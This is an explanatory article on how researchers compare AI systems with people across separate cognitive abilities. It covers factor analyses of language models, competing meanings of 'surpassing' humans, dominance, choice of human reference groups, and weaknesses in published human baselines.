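# Measuring whether machines surpass people across separate cognitive abilities

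## What is compared, and what surpassing people can mean

Researchers compare machine and human intelligence by giving AI systems and people the same mental tests and judging from the scores whether the machines match or surpass people. They do this to track progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely used name for AI with the breadth of human mental ability. Psychologists, who have tested people for more than a century, measure a number of abilities, and the same person can be strong in one and weak in another. Public debate usually treats intelligence as a single quantity, of which a machine has more or less than a person.

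GPT-6 Astra, a model that OpenAI released in September 2026, shows why the difference matters. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with those words. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks a slightly later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, second among all models in factual recall. That ranking includes no people, but it is safe to assume that hardly any adult could answer as many questions as Astra across as many subjects.

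Models can fall well short of people at reading social scenes. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models and twenty paid annotators on 522 open-ended questions about photographs and video clips. On the questions about people's intentions, beliefs and social roles, GPT-6 Astra got 46.1% right and the annotators 89.1%. One question asks whether several people photographed around a parked aircraft are visitors or crew. The open access panels suggest they are crew, but GPT-6 Astra answered "visitors" on all three attempts, according to *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) by Elorian, the benchmark's co-developer.

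The size of that gap partly reflects how Guo and colleagues chose the questions. They kept only those on which every reviewer agreed, which removed 85% of the 3,466 drafts and left out the questions on which people disagree. Their headline human figure is also a group average, so it doesn't show how many individuals the model would beat. On a different social task, judging whether two people know each other, the best models in *FriendBench* (2026) were as accurate as the human crowd, although they made less use of what they could see.

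GPT-6 Astra surely knows more than the twenty annotators, but it is worse at interpreting a photograph of strangers. These results don't provide a way to weigh one ability against the other, so we can't conclude from them whether the model is smarter than the annotators overall.

### Four abilities

Four abilities cover much of what people have in mind when they ask the question.

Raw capacity is how much a mind can hold and process at once, how fast it does so, and how well it reasons through new problems. People use it when they keep a running total while comparing two prices in a shop, or when they find the rule behind a grid of unfamiliar shapes and supply the missing one.

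Accessible knowledge is what a mind knows and can produce correctly when asked. A name on the tip of the tongue does not count, because it is stored but the speaker cannot retrieve it. A colleague who can say offhand which year a law came into force is using accessible knowledge, and a vocabulary or general-knowledge quiz taken without notes tests it.

Switching is changing to another task or rule when the situation requires it, without carrying over the old one. British drivers do it when they leave the ferry in France and keep to the right. Psychologists test it by having people sort cards by colour, then making shape the correct rule partway through. They measure how long a person goes on sorting by colour after the change.

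Social perception is the ability to read what other people feel, intend and believe from their words, faces, voices and movement. A host uses it to notice that a guest wants to go home. In one of their video questions, Guo and colleagues ask why a person has stopped running after a bus.

A set of scores, one for each ability, is an ability profile.

### How psychologists arrived at separate abilities

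The evidence that human abilities are distinct comes mainly from factor analysis. Researchers give many tests to many people, correlate the scores on every pair of tests, and look for the smallest number of underlying quantities, or factors, that could have produced those correlations.

If a single factor lay behind all the scores, each test would have a loading, a number for how strongly it reflects the factor, and the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their loadings. For four tests A, B, C and D, the correlation of A with B times that of C with D would then equal the correlation of A with C times that of B with D, because both products contain the same four loadings. In an example with invented figures but a typical pattern, A and B are knowledge quizzes that correlate at 0.75, C and D are pattern puzzles that correlate at 0.70, and every quiz correlates with every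 puzzle at 0.45. The first product is 0.525 and the second is about 0.20. One factor cannot produce these correlations, so there must be at least one more, which the quizzes share with each other but not with the puzzles.

The correlation of 0.45 between quizzes and puzzles fits a wider pattern, in which people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on the others. This tendency is the general factor, which Charles Spearman inferred in 1904 from children's marks in unrelated school subjects. Louis Thurstone instead emphasized several "primary" abilities, and their disagreement led to the first models that arrange specific abilities beneath a general one, according to *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance*.

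The distinction that bears most directly on machines is Raymond Cattell's, between fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, and crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. Fluid ability peaks at around twenty and then declines, while knowledge keeps growing for decades, so a single score would hide these opposite trends. Cattell and his student John Horn developed the distinction into a theory, which Horn later extended to nine or ten broad abilities.

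John Carroll arrived at much the same list by a different method, reanalysing 461 sets of test data. In 1993 he published a model with three layers: narrow abilities at the bottom, broad ones in the middle and the general factor at the top. *Giftedness*, a 2026 review, counts more than 70 narrow abilities and eight broad ones in the model. Horn never accepted the general factor, though Carroll thought the evidence for it was overwhelming. The two theories still merged, largely because both men advised the team behind the Woodcock–Johnson, a widely used intelligence test. *Carroll's Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* recounts this history. Psychologists call the result the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, and many current intelligence tests follow it.

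This history gives two reasons for care in applying the theory to machines. First, researchers have never settled on the number of broad abilities. *The Precipitous Decline in Reasoning and Other Key Abilities with Age* reports that experts now recognize perhaps as many as twenty, including working memory, which Carroll had classed as a narrow ability. Using four is therefore a working choice, and a finer division would be just as legitimate. Second, and more seriously, factor analysis detects only differences between people, so an ability that almost every adult has to the same degree hardly affects the correlations. Telling aircraft crew from visitors may be close to such an ability, and GPT-6 Astra fails at it. Whether machines have a general factor of their own is a separate question that only data from machines can answer.

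### Where the four abilities sit in the two main schemes

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, sets out a scheme designed with machines in mind that divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions (steering thought and action toward a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that draw on several building blocks. The scheme covers what a system can accomplish and leaves aside how it does so. By that standard, the models in *FriendBench* that were as accurate as the crowd count as matching it, even though they reached their answers differently.

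| Ability | Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory | Burnell and colleagues' faculties |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capacity | Fluid reasoning, short-term or working memory, processing speed | Fluid reasoning (under problem solving), working memory (under executive functions), attention capacity (under attention) |
| Accessible knowledge | Crystallised intelligence, long-term storage and retrieval | Semantic memory (under memory) |
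| Switching | No broad ability of its own | Cognitive flexibility and part of inhibitory control (both under executive functions) |
| Social perception | None of Carroll's eight | Social perception and theory of mind (both under social cognition) |

Accessible knowledge has the closest match between the two schemes. Its counterpart, crystallised intelligence, is somewhat wider because it includes reasoning with procedures a person has already learned, but a knowledge test is recognisably the same in both.

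Raw capacity comprises several parts that psychologists treat as separate broad abilities, and Burnell and colleagues divide them among three faculties. They leave speed out of their ten faculties because a machine's response time depends on its hardware and network as well as on its thinking, but they want evaluators to record it in every evaluation. A machine could easily be very fast and only middling at new problems, so a single figure for raw capacity should be reported with its components.

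Executive functions include switching between rules, planning, goal setting and working memory, which is a matter of raw capacity. A system that can hold a lot in working memory but keeps applying an old rule when it should switch would get a moderate score for executive functions as a whole. That score would not reflect either its strong memory or its poor switching, so evaluators need to measure switching separately.

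Of the abilities compared here, social perception matches the categories of Burnell and colleagues least closely. They use the term for interpreting cues such as facial expression and tone of voice, and call reasoning about what others believe or want "theory of mind". The definition used here includes both but excludes the other skills they place under social cognition, such as negotiation and persuasion. Psychology doesn't provide a firmer basis for this definition, although *The inter-association between face processing, intelligence, and autistic-like nonverbal communication* treats the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory as a framework that researchers can extend with further dimensions.

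A composite also makes it hard to tell why a model failed. When Guo and colleagues sorted the models' errors on theory-of-mind questions by cause, 39% came from missing a decisive visual cue, 22% from misidentifying an object, a person or a role, and 23% from misjudging intent. Much of what looks like poor social reasoning in these models may therefore be poor visual perception.

### Four meanings of "surpass"

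Two people with the same complete profile of a machine's abilities can disagree about whether it has surpassed humans, because they mean different things by "surpassed". For example, a hypothetical system might be at the 90th percentile for raw capacity, the 99th for accessible knowledge, the 60th for switching and the 15th for social perception. Each percentile is the percentage of a reference group (the people chosen for the comparison) that the system outscores.

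Surpassing people can mean being better than them on at least one ability. The system is better than a typical person on three. A pocket calculator also meets this standard, on arithmetic, so the standard alone shows little about whether a machine surpasses people more broadly.

If surpassing people means being better on average, the system passes again, because the mean of its four percentiles is 66, which is above 50. Its high percentile in knowledge offsets its low one in social perception.

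If surpassing people means being *better on every ability than a typical person*, the system fails because its lowest score, 15 for social perception, is too low. If engineers raised that score to 55 and changed nothing else, the system would pass.

Surpassing people could mean being better than nearly anyone on every ability. Burnell and colleagues set this threshold at the 99th percentile on every faculty they distinguish. They considered requiring the system to equal the best person in the sample, but the uncertainty around a maximum is difficult to quantify. The improved system's lowest score is 55, so it falls far short of the 99th-percentile threshold.

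Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, describes three ways of summarising a system's results over a set of problems: by its best result, by its worst, or by an average that weights each problem by its probability of coming up. When these are applied to abilities instead of problems, the best result corresponds to the first meaning of surpassing people, the average corresponds to the second, and the worst result underlies both of the stricter meanings.

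Burnell and colleagues consider the worst result important because they expect a system with a serious weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They say that empirical work still has to establish this hypothesis.

The third meaning is also weaker than it seems. Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median on all ten faculties can match at least half of the human sample. This is true for each faculty separately but not necessarily for all ten together, because the people the system beats on knowledge may not be the same people it beats on switching. If four abilities were unrelated, a system exactly at the median on each would outscore only one person in sixteen on all four. With ten unrelated faculties, the share would be about one in a thousand. Human abilities do correlate, so the real share is higher, but it reaches a half only if they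 correlate perfectly. The fourth meaning does not have this weakness, because a system at the 99th percentile on four abilities outscores at least 96% of people on all four, however the abilities are related. Being at least as good as someone on every ability, and better on at least one, is called dominance. It is the only claim to be "smarter" that does not depend on how the abilities are weighted.

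Published definitions of AGI mix these meanings. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, which is close to the third meaning with a more demanding reference group. OpenAI's definition, as Franzen quotes it, describes systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition counts jobs rather than abilities, so a system that reads faces badly could still meet it, provided that most paid work does not require reading faces.

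A machine that led humans on every ability would surpass them, and saying so requires no common scale. Some people therefore go too far when they conclude from the variety of abilities that talk of machines surpassing humans is confused. *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It site, which accompanies a book about the dangers of superintelligence, grants that intelligence is not one quantity. It points out that the same is true among animals, yet humans have far surpassed chimpanzees. The analogy is sound, but it gives no reason to think that machines lead on every ability now, and the aircraft photograph is evidence that they did not in September 2026.

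### The order of work

To replace impressions with a profile, Burnell and colleagues propose a protocol in three stages.

1. Test the system on a broad set of tasks. Each task should isolate one ability. The set should vary in difficulty and format, stay out of public view so that no system can have trained on the answers, and pass an audit by an independent party.
2. Collect human baselines on the same tasks, with the same instructions, response format and tools. For the people, Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.
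3. Build the profile. For each faculty, work out what percentage of the sample the system outscores, and state the uncertainty. Some of it comes from badly made tasks, some from tasks that measure something other than the intended ability, and some from the habit that AI systems have of answering the same question differently from one run to the next.

The order matters because a mistake at one stage carries into the next. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* completes much of the first stage and part of the second. People and models answered the same questions in the same free-form way, but twenty annotators from a data-labelling company are not a representative sample, and an average of 89.1% is not enough to place the model at a percentile.

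Whether a model surpasses people can depend on its harness, the software that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model a score of 99.9%. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives it 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. If the average person scored 80%, the model would be ahead by the first figure and behind by the second.

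The three stages need two more steps. Before testing, someone has to check that the abilities vary separately in machines, since four scores that always rise and fall together give no more information than one. After the profile is complete, someone has to choose a combining rule, the formula or condition that turns the profile into a verdict. The protocol leaves that choice open.

Some of the four abilities have more good tests than others. When DeepMind published the scheme, it also offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests in the five areas with the largest gaps. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) includes executive functions, which contain switching, and social cognition, which contains social perception, among these areas. Knowledge has many more tests, and it is also the ability on which machines look strongest.

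## Finding out whether the abilities come apart in machines

Researchers can look for separate abilities in machines much as psychologists found them in people. They treat each AI model as a test-taker, give many models the same tests, and see whether a model's score on one test predicts its score on another.

### How to test for separateness

The first step is to calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation near 1 means that the models rank in almost the same order on both tests, with similar gaps between them. A correlation near 0 means that a model's score on one test doesn't help predict its score on the other.

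In the factor analysis that follows, squaring a test's loading on a factor gives the share of the variance between models on that test that the factor explains. A loading of 0.9, for example, corresponds to 81%. With a single factor, the average of these squares over all the tests is the share of the total variance that the factor explains. To decide how many factors to keep, researchers often use parallel analysis. They generate random scores for the same number of models and tests, and discard any factor that explains no more variance than the corresponding factor in the random scores.

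Correlations summarise a group of models and can hide exceptions, so the last step is to look for pairs of models whose ranking reverses from one test to another. A model may do well on a knowledge quiz and badly on a social test only because the social test is harder. If one model leads on the quiz and another leads on the social test, difficulty can't explain the result, because both took the same two tests. The differences have to be larger than the variation between repeated runs of the same model.

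### Factor analyses of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues were the first to apply factor analysis to language models, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). They extracted three factors from published results for 29 models on 27 tasks. Scores on the tasks correlated at 0.56 on average. Comprehension, which covers tasks such as summarising an article, explained 33% of the variance. Language modelling, the prediction of the next word in a text, explained 31%, and reasoning explained 17%.

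In their data, the ranking of two models reverses between language modelling and reasoning. On scales where the average model scores zero, BLOOM, an open model from 2022, scored 1.06 for language modelling and −0.01 for reasoning, while OpenAI's text-davinci-003 scored 0.47 and 3.58. Training may explain part of this, since models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better and predict text worse.

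The sample was small for this method, with barely more models than tasks, and the three factors fitted the data poorly. A second analysis with a method better suited to small samples gave nearly the same three factors, which makes the result more credible.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) used far more data in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They began with 3,862 language models from a public repository, removed near-duplicates and withdrawn models, and reported results for 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, mathematical knowledge, specialised knowledge, and reading and writing. They expected four matching factors beneath a general one, but a statistical model with that structure produced negative variances, which are impossible. The statistical model that fit had a general factor, which explained 66% of the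 variance, and one weaker factor that the knowledge and reading tests shared.

Newer models show an even stronger general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analysed the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, including graduate-level science questions, competition mathematics and programming. Parallel analysis indicated a single factor. Its loadings ran from 0.77 to 0.94, and it explained 75% of the variance (the average of the squared loadings).

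| Test-takers | Tests | Average correlation | What the analysis found |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, typical figures from Ilić and Gignac | Varied | 0.45 to 0.50 | A general factor that explains 40–50% of the variance, with narrower factors beneath it |
| 29 models, Burnell and colleagues | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors that together explain 82% |
| 591 models, Ilić and Gignac | 12 | 0.73 | A general factor that explains 66%, and one weaker factor |
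| 156 models, Haznitrama and colleagues | 10 | About 0.75, calculated from the loadings | One factor that explains 75% |

Machine abilities look more unified than human ones in the table partly because of the tests used. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, so their scores contain less random error, which lowers correlations. When Ilić and Gignac kept only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell from 0.73 to 0.63. They also had no tests of spatial ability, and a narrow set of tests inflates a general factor. Even so, 0.63 is above the human figure, and 0.73 is above the 0.55 to 0.60 found among the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test.

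Larger models also tend to be better at most things. In the sample of 591 models, a model's general score correlated at 0.54 with its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Mixing small models with large ones therefore raises all the correlations between abilities. Similarly, if psychologists tested children aged four to sixteen as one group, vocabulary and puzzle-solving would look like almost the same ability, because older children are better at both. These analyses don't measure how strong the general factor is among leading models of similar size and age.

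Evaluators also can't assume that a test measures the same ability in machines as its human label suggests. HellaSwag, a test that asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, appears in two of the studies. Burnell and colleagues classed it as a test of knowledge, while Ilić and Gignac classed it as a test of fluid reasoning. Among the 591 models, it correlated at 0.83 to 0.86 with the knowledge tests, but only at 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning.

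A factor analysis can only find abilities that its tests measure. Neither of the two larger studies tested social perception or switching, so their general factors give little evidence about whether those two abilities vary separately from the rest. A finer analysis can also divide what looks like one ability. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) splits broad dimensions such as "language understanding" into several skills that vary differently from model to model, including the comprehension of long documents.

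### Where machine abilities separate

Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models from 2025 three tests that psychologists use on people: pattern puzzles with a missing piece, a search for tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes known to be empty, and the card-sorting test of switching. The models' average scores across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with their average scores on standard benchmarks. Their scores on the picture version of the pattern puzzles alone correlated with the benchmark averages at only 0.09. With only ten models, the true value of the latter correlation could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.7.

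Individual models give better evidence, because one can be far ahead of another on one test and far behind it on a second. On 140 picture puzzles, Qwen3-VL-235B, an open model from Alibaba, got 49% right and OpenAI's GPT-5 got 28%. On the easier picture version of the box search, scored from 0 to 1, GPT-5 averaged 0.93 and Qwen 0.03.

Both tests measure raw capacity, so even within this one ability a model can be strong in one component and weak in another. But Qwen's low score on the box search came at least partly from trouble reading the grid, and may not reflect a weak memory. The model scored a perfect 1.0 when the same search was given as text, and in the picture version it often chose boxes that did not exist.

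On all three tests, the models did better with text than with pictures. The eleven people who did the box search showed no significant difference between the two, and people found the pattern puzzles much harder as text than as pictures. Machine performance may therefore differ more between text and pictures than between some of the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people.

In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, people and machines also failed the box search for different reasons. People forgot which boxes they had opened, and their average score rose from 0.90 to 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had that record, but several still scored close to zero on the harder picture version, so access to past information did not ensure that a model used it well.

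### Why a general factor does not make a profile even

Suppose that three models stand at the 90th, 95th and 99th percentiles of people on knowledge, and at the 20th, 30th and 40th on social perception. The two abilities then correlate at 0.998, and a factor analysis of many models like these would find one factor that explained nearly all the variation in their scores. Yet each model scores higher than at least 90% of people on knowledge and lower than most people on social perception.

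The reason is that a correlation measures how each model differs from the average model, not how it compares with people. If all three models gained 50 percentile points on social perception, they would be at the 70th, 80th and 90th percentiles and their profiles would be much more even, but the correlation would still be 0.998.

A developer who only wants to know which of these models is best could use the knowledge quiz alone, since the third model scores highest on both abilities, followed by the second and then the first. The quiz alone would not be enough to compare the models with people. It would predict a new model's social perception only after someone had measured both abilities in several models and in people, and only while new models followed the same pattern. Training a model specifically on social scenes could break that pattern.

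### How often one mind dominates another

All three models are ahead of the median person on knowledge and behind on social perception, so neither the models nor the median person is ahead on every ability. How often such mixed results occur depends on how strongly the abilities correlate.

If the four abilities are independent and Ann and Ben are two people picked at random, Ann has a one in two chance of beating Ben on any one ability, and so a one in sixteen chance of beating him on all four. Ben has the same chance of beating her. So in one pair out of eight, on average, one person is better at all four abilities, and in the other seven each person is better at something.

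Suppose instead that every pair of abilities correlates at 0.5, near the top of the usual range for human tests, and that scores follow normal distributions. Each score then behaves like the sum of a part shared by all four abilities and an equally variable part specific to that ability. Ann wins on an ability if her lead in the shared part is greater than Ben's lead in the specific part, so to win on all four, her shared lead must be greater than each of his four specific leads. Leads can be negative. The five leads are independent and have the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the largest, and Ann has a 1 in 5 chance of winning on all four. Ben has the same chance, so one person beats the other on all four abilities in 2 out of 5 pairs.

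In the sample of 591 models, the average correlation between tests is 0.73. At that correlation, dominance would occur in about 57% of pairs. Dominance becomes rarer as the list of abilities grows. With ten abilities, it occurs in 1 out of 512 pairs if the abilities are independent, and in 2 out of 11 if they correlate at 0.5.

By the same reasoning, a machine at the human median on each of four abilities would beat one in sixteen people on all four if the abilities were independent, and one in five if the correlation between them were 0.5.

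The limit is tighter for an uneven machine, which can't dominate more people than it beats on its weakest ability. The model at the 99th percentile for knowledge and the 40th for social perception can dominate at most 40% of people, and at most 1% can dominate it. The remaining people, at least 59%, are better than the model at one ability but not the other. Whether the model is smarter than they are depends on how much each ability counts.

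### Whether intelligence can be ranked at all

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence is not a single dimension. He pointed out that nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it buried several thousand acorns, which no person could do, but few people would call it smarter than a human.

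A few weeks before Kelly's essay appeared, *On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (Garfinkel et al., 2017) satirized this kind of argument by "proving" that machines can never be larger than humans. Size could mean height, weight or volume, people differ on all of these, and there is no agreed measure of largeness, so any machine will supposedly be larger than people in some ways and smaller in others. Yet a cargo ship is larger than a person by every one of these measures. The satire shows that having many dimensions doesn't rule out a comparison, but it doesn't show that AI will surpass people on every dimension. A fishing rod is longer than a person but much lighter, so which one is larger depends on the measure chosen.

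Ed Felten, a computer scientist, replied to Kelly in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*. Playing centre field in baseball takes several skills, including running, throwing and hitting. Every professional centre fielder is far better than Felten at all of them, so each is a better centre fielder than he is, however the skills are weighted. Likewise, a machine that surpassed people on every dimension of intelligence would be more intelligent than people, however the dimensions were weighted.

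Felten is right that this refutes Kelly's claim that the phrase is meaningless. But dominance ranks only some pairs of people. If human abilities correlate at 0.5, three out of five pairs remain unranked, and Kelly's objection has real force for those pairs. One of Felten's readers also objected that everyone knows which skills a centre fielder needs, but people don't agree in the same way about intelligence. Ties aside, adding an ability to the list can remove a case of dominance but never create one, so any claim that a machine dominates people depends on which abilities are listed.

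Kelly also predicted that no single machine will ever do everything better than we do. He based this partly on an engineering maxim that no design can be the best at everything, because improving one feature makes another worse. If such trade-offs governed language models, the models that did better on some tests would do worse on others, but Ilić and Gignac found that all 66 correlations among their 12 tests were positive. The link between instruction training and poorer text prediction suggests that trade-offs do occur, but they have not stopped models from improving at many things at once. Trade-offs also limit only what a machine can do with given resources, so a machine with far more resources than a brain could fall short of the best possible design for every ability and still beat people on all of them.

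His historical evidence is harder to dismiss. After two centuries of industry, machines as a group beat people at running, lifting and cutting, yet no single machine beats an average person at every physical task. The general factor suggests language models may not follow this pattern, because progress on one mental test has usually come with progress on others, but so far that evidence comes mostly from text.

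The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) defend a more careful version of Kelly's view in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in various environments. There are countless possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. Any formula that reduces them to one number is therefore arbitrary, because an equally plausible formula would give a very different result. For example, the model is at the 99th percentile for knowledge and the 40th for social perception, and a person might be at the 60th and 85th. The person scores higher (72.5 to 69.5) if the two abilities count equally, but the model scores higher (about 79 to 68) if knowledge counts double.

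They call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman strengths with failures that few humans would show, sometimes within the same domain. They expect people to stay ahead at some things as long as machines and brains work differently. That forecast could be wrong, but their argument against a single score doesn't depend on it. They also suggest, following the psychologist Howard Gardner, that human intellectual skills correlate poorly. This suggestion is weaker, because correlations of 0.45 to 0.50 are not poor, but their argument doesn't depend on it either.

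Chilson and Schwitzgebel also explain why an IQ score means less for a machine than for a person. In people, skill at IQ puzzles goes along with a wider range of abilities, so a short test can stand in for many longer ones. But a model may do well on the puzzles and lack the other abilities, so its score is evidence only of skill at puzzles until someone tests the rest. Similarly, one absurd mistake shows that a model has a blind spot but doesn't show that it is weak in general.

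The comparison between humans and chimpanzees shows how people reach a verdict when neither side is better at every ability. AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?* concedes that chimpanzees may be smarter than adult humans in a few very specific ways, but argues that this stopped mattering once humans could irrigate deserts, eradicate diseases and decide whether chimpanzees survive. This verdict is reasonable, but it gives nearly all the weight to power over the world. By that standard, a machine could surpass people while still reading faces worse than most adults do.

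## Choosing the people and the scale to compare with

A machine's percentile depends on the people it is compared with. Suppose a model scores 65 on a knowledge test. A random sample of adults averages 50 with a standard deviation of 15, adults who finished upper secondary school average 60 with a standard deviation of 12, and specialists average 80 with a standard deviation of 10. If scores in each group are normally distributed, the model is at the 84th percentile of all adults, the 66th of those who finished upper secondary school and the 7th of specialists. These figures are invented, but the percentile of any real score can also change with the comparison group, even if the model stays the same.

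### What each reference group can tell us

| Reference group | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Crowd workers | Does the machine beat people who do small online tasks for pay? |
| Representative adults | Does it beat a typical adult of a given country? |
| Adults with upper secondary education | Does it beat people with the schooling that much ordinary work assumes? |
| Well-educated adults | Does it match an able generalist? |
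| Experts | Does it match specialists in their own field? |
| The best performer | Does it go beyond anything a person in the sample has done? |
| The world population | How rare would its performance be among everyone alive? |

Burnell and colleagues chose adults with at least an upper secondary education as a compromise. They wanted to sample widely, but real tasks often need knowledge and abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood, and typically with formal education. Schooling adds a great deal to what people know and probably much less to how well they read faces. Comparing a machine with educated adults rather than all adults should therefore lower its percentile more for knowledge than for social perception.

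Experts are a better comparison group for a test of one subject than for a profile of several abilities. The usual expert score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, comes from people answering in their own field, and a chemist may be quite ordinary at reading faces. To work out how many people a model surpasses on every ability, evaluators need the same people to take all the tests. They can't work it out by comparing the model with chemists on knowledge and with crowd workers on social perception, because nobody took both tests.

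The best human score depends on how many people are tested, because a larger sample usually contains a better performer. On an IQ-type scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 20 random people scores about 128 on average, the best of 1,000 about 149 and the best of 10,000 about 158. Some benchmarks combine the successes of several people. ARC Prize lists the human score on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of puzzles, as 100% because each puzzle was solved by at least two people, but it puts the average person at 60%. A model that solved 85% would beat the average person but fall short of the "human" score, which perhaps no individual has reached.

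In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose the world population, seemingly the most neutral choice, as the standard. They acknowledge that it includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, which makes it easier to beat than a sample of healthy, educated adults. Large countries such as India and China also dominate it. It is a reasonable basis for saying how rare an ability is, but a poor one for deciding whether a machine could do an adult's job.

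Crowd workers are easy to recruit, but some now get their answers from language models. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones and privacy in mid-2025 and looked for signs of this, especially copying and pasting. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific, a recruitment platform, and 83.7% of 49 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm individual cases, and estimates vary. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of Prolific participants reported using language models for open-ended questions.

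Participants who consult a model could greatly change a human baseline, the human score with which evaluators compare a machine. Suppose people would score 60% on a test unaided, the model they consult scores 90%, and everyone whom Xu and Malkin would flag copies all of its answers. The average "human" score would then be about 62% on Prolific and 85% on Mechanical Turk, so a machine that scores 80% would beat the Prolific average but not the Mechanical Turk average.

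Asking people not to use AI may help. Xu and Malkin asked this of 50 Prolific workers and flagged none of them, although the drop from four flagged workers to none could be chance. On Mechanical Turk, they disabled copying and pasting instead, and data quality got worse.

### What published baselines leave out

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI evaluations, called for more rigour and transparency, and offered a reporting checklist. According to Romero and colleagues, who include Wei, such reviews found small samples, participants chosen because they were easy to recruit, different sets of questions for people and models, and no statement of uncertainty.

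*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later audit, counts some of these gaps in the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks of questions about images. Fifty-two reports had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. The remaining 21, about a fifth, gave both. Without the sample size, a reader can't tell whether a model's three-point lead over people could be due to chance. Kang and colleagues add that poor documentation doesn't prove the studies were careless.

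*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, would close most of these gaps. Developers who follow it have to report the number of human participants, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them and what resources they could use. They also have to report any differences between the human test and the machine's, and explain why if they have no human baseline. The same list would work for a test of social perception, since nothing in it is specific to chemistry or biology.

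Even a well-documented baseline can be too high if its makers choose the questions by how well people did on them. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of tasks meant to be easy for people, four people attempted each of 315 candidate tasks and got 80.3% right. The developers dropped every task that fewer than three of the four had solved, and made further cuts. On the 136 tasks that remained, the same people got 90.8% right.

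Some of that rise is real, because the remaining tasks are easier, but some of it is luck. A task stayed in if three people happened to succeed on it, and their successes then counted toward the human score, so that score could not have fallen below 75%. Four new people would probably do somewhat worse on the same 136 tasks. Selecting the tasks with one group and measuring the baseline with another would avoid this problem.

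### Percentiles and their limit at the top

Percentiles are easy to understand and work well near the middle of the range. They also allow comparisons between abilities, since a score at the 60th percentile is higher than 60% of people's scores, whether the test measures knowledge or switching. But a one-point rise in percentile doesn't always represent the same improvement in score. If scores follow a normal distribution, going from the 98th percentile to the 99th takes about eleven times as large an improvement as going from the 50th to the 51st.

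Percentiles cannot show how far a model exceeds the best person in the sample. A model that narrowly beats that person and one that solves problems no human could solve both outscore 100% of the sample. Burnell and colleagues want further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from a profile at the 99th percentile, because even a highly representative sample is unlikely to include the full range of human ability.

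Small samples make this worse. If a model beats 99 out of 100 randomly chosen people, the 95% confidence interval for the share of people who are better than it runs from about 1 in 4,000 to 1 in 18. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of people are better, the model would have to beat everyone in a random sample of 299. To show that at most 1 in 4,900 are better, it would have to beat everyone in a sample of nearly 15,000.

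A logarithmic scale spreads out the top of the range. It spaces 1 person in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 evenly, whereas percentiles put them close together at 99, 99.9 and 99.99. It still requires data on rare performances, so its users have to test very many people or estimate the rarity by other means.

### Rating the questions instead of ranking the people

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the difficulty of the questions. Their system, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has 18 scales. Each has a rubric for judging how much of one thing a question demands, from level 0 (none) to level 5 and above (very high). Eleven scales cover capabilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The last two rate how unusual a question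 is and its "volume", the time a competent person needs to read and complete it.

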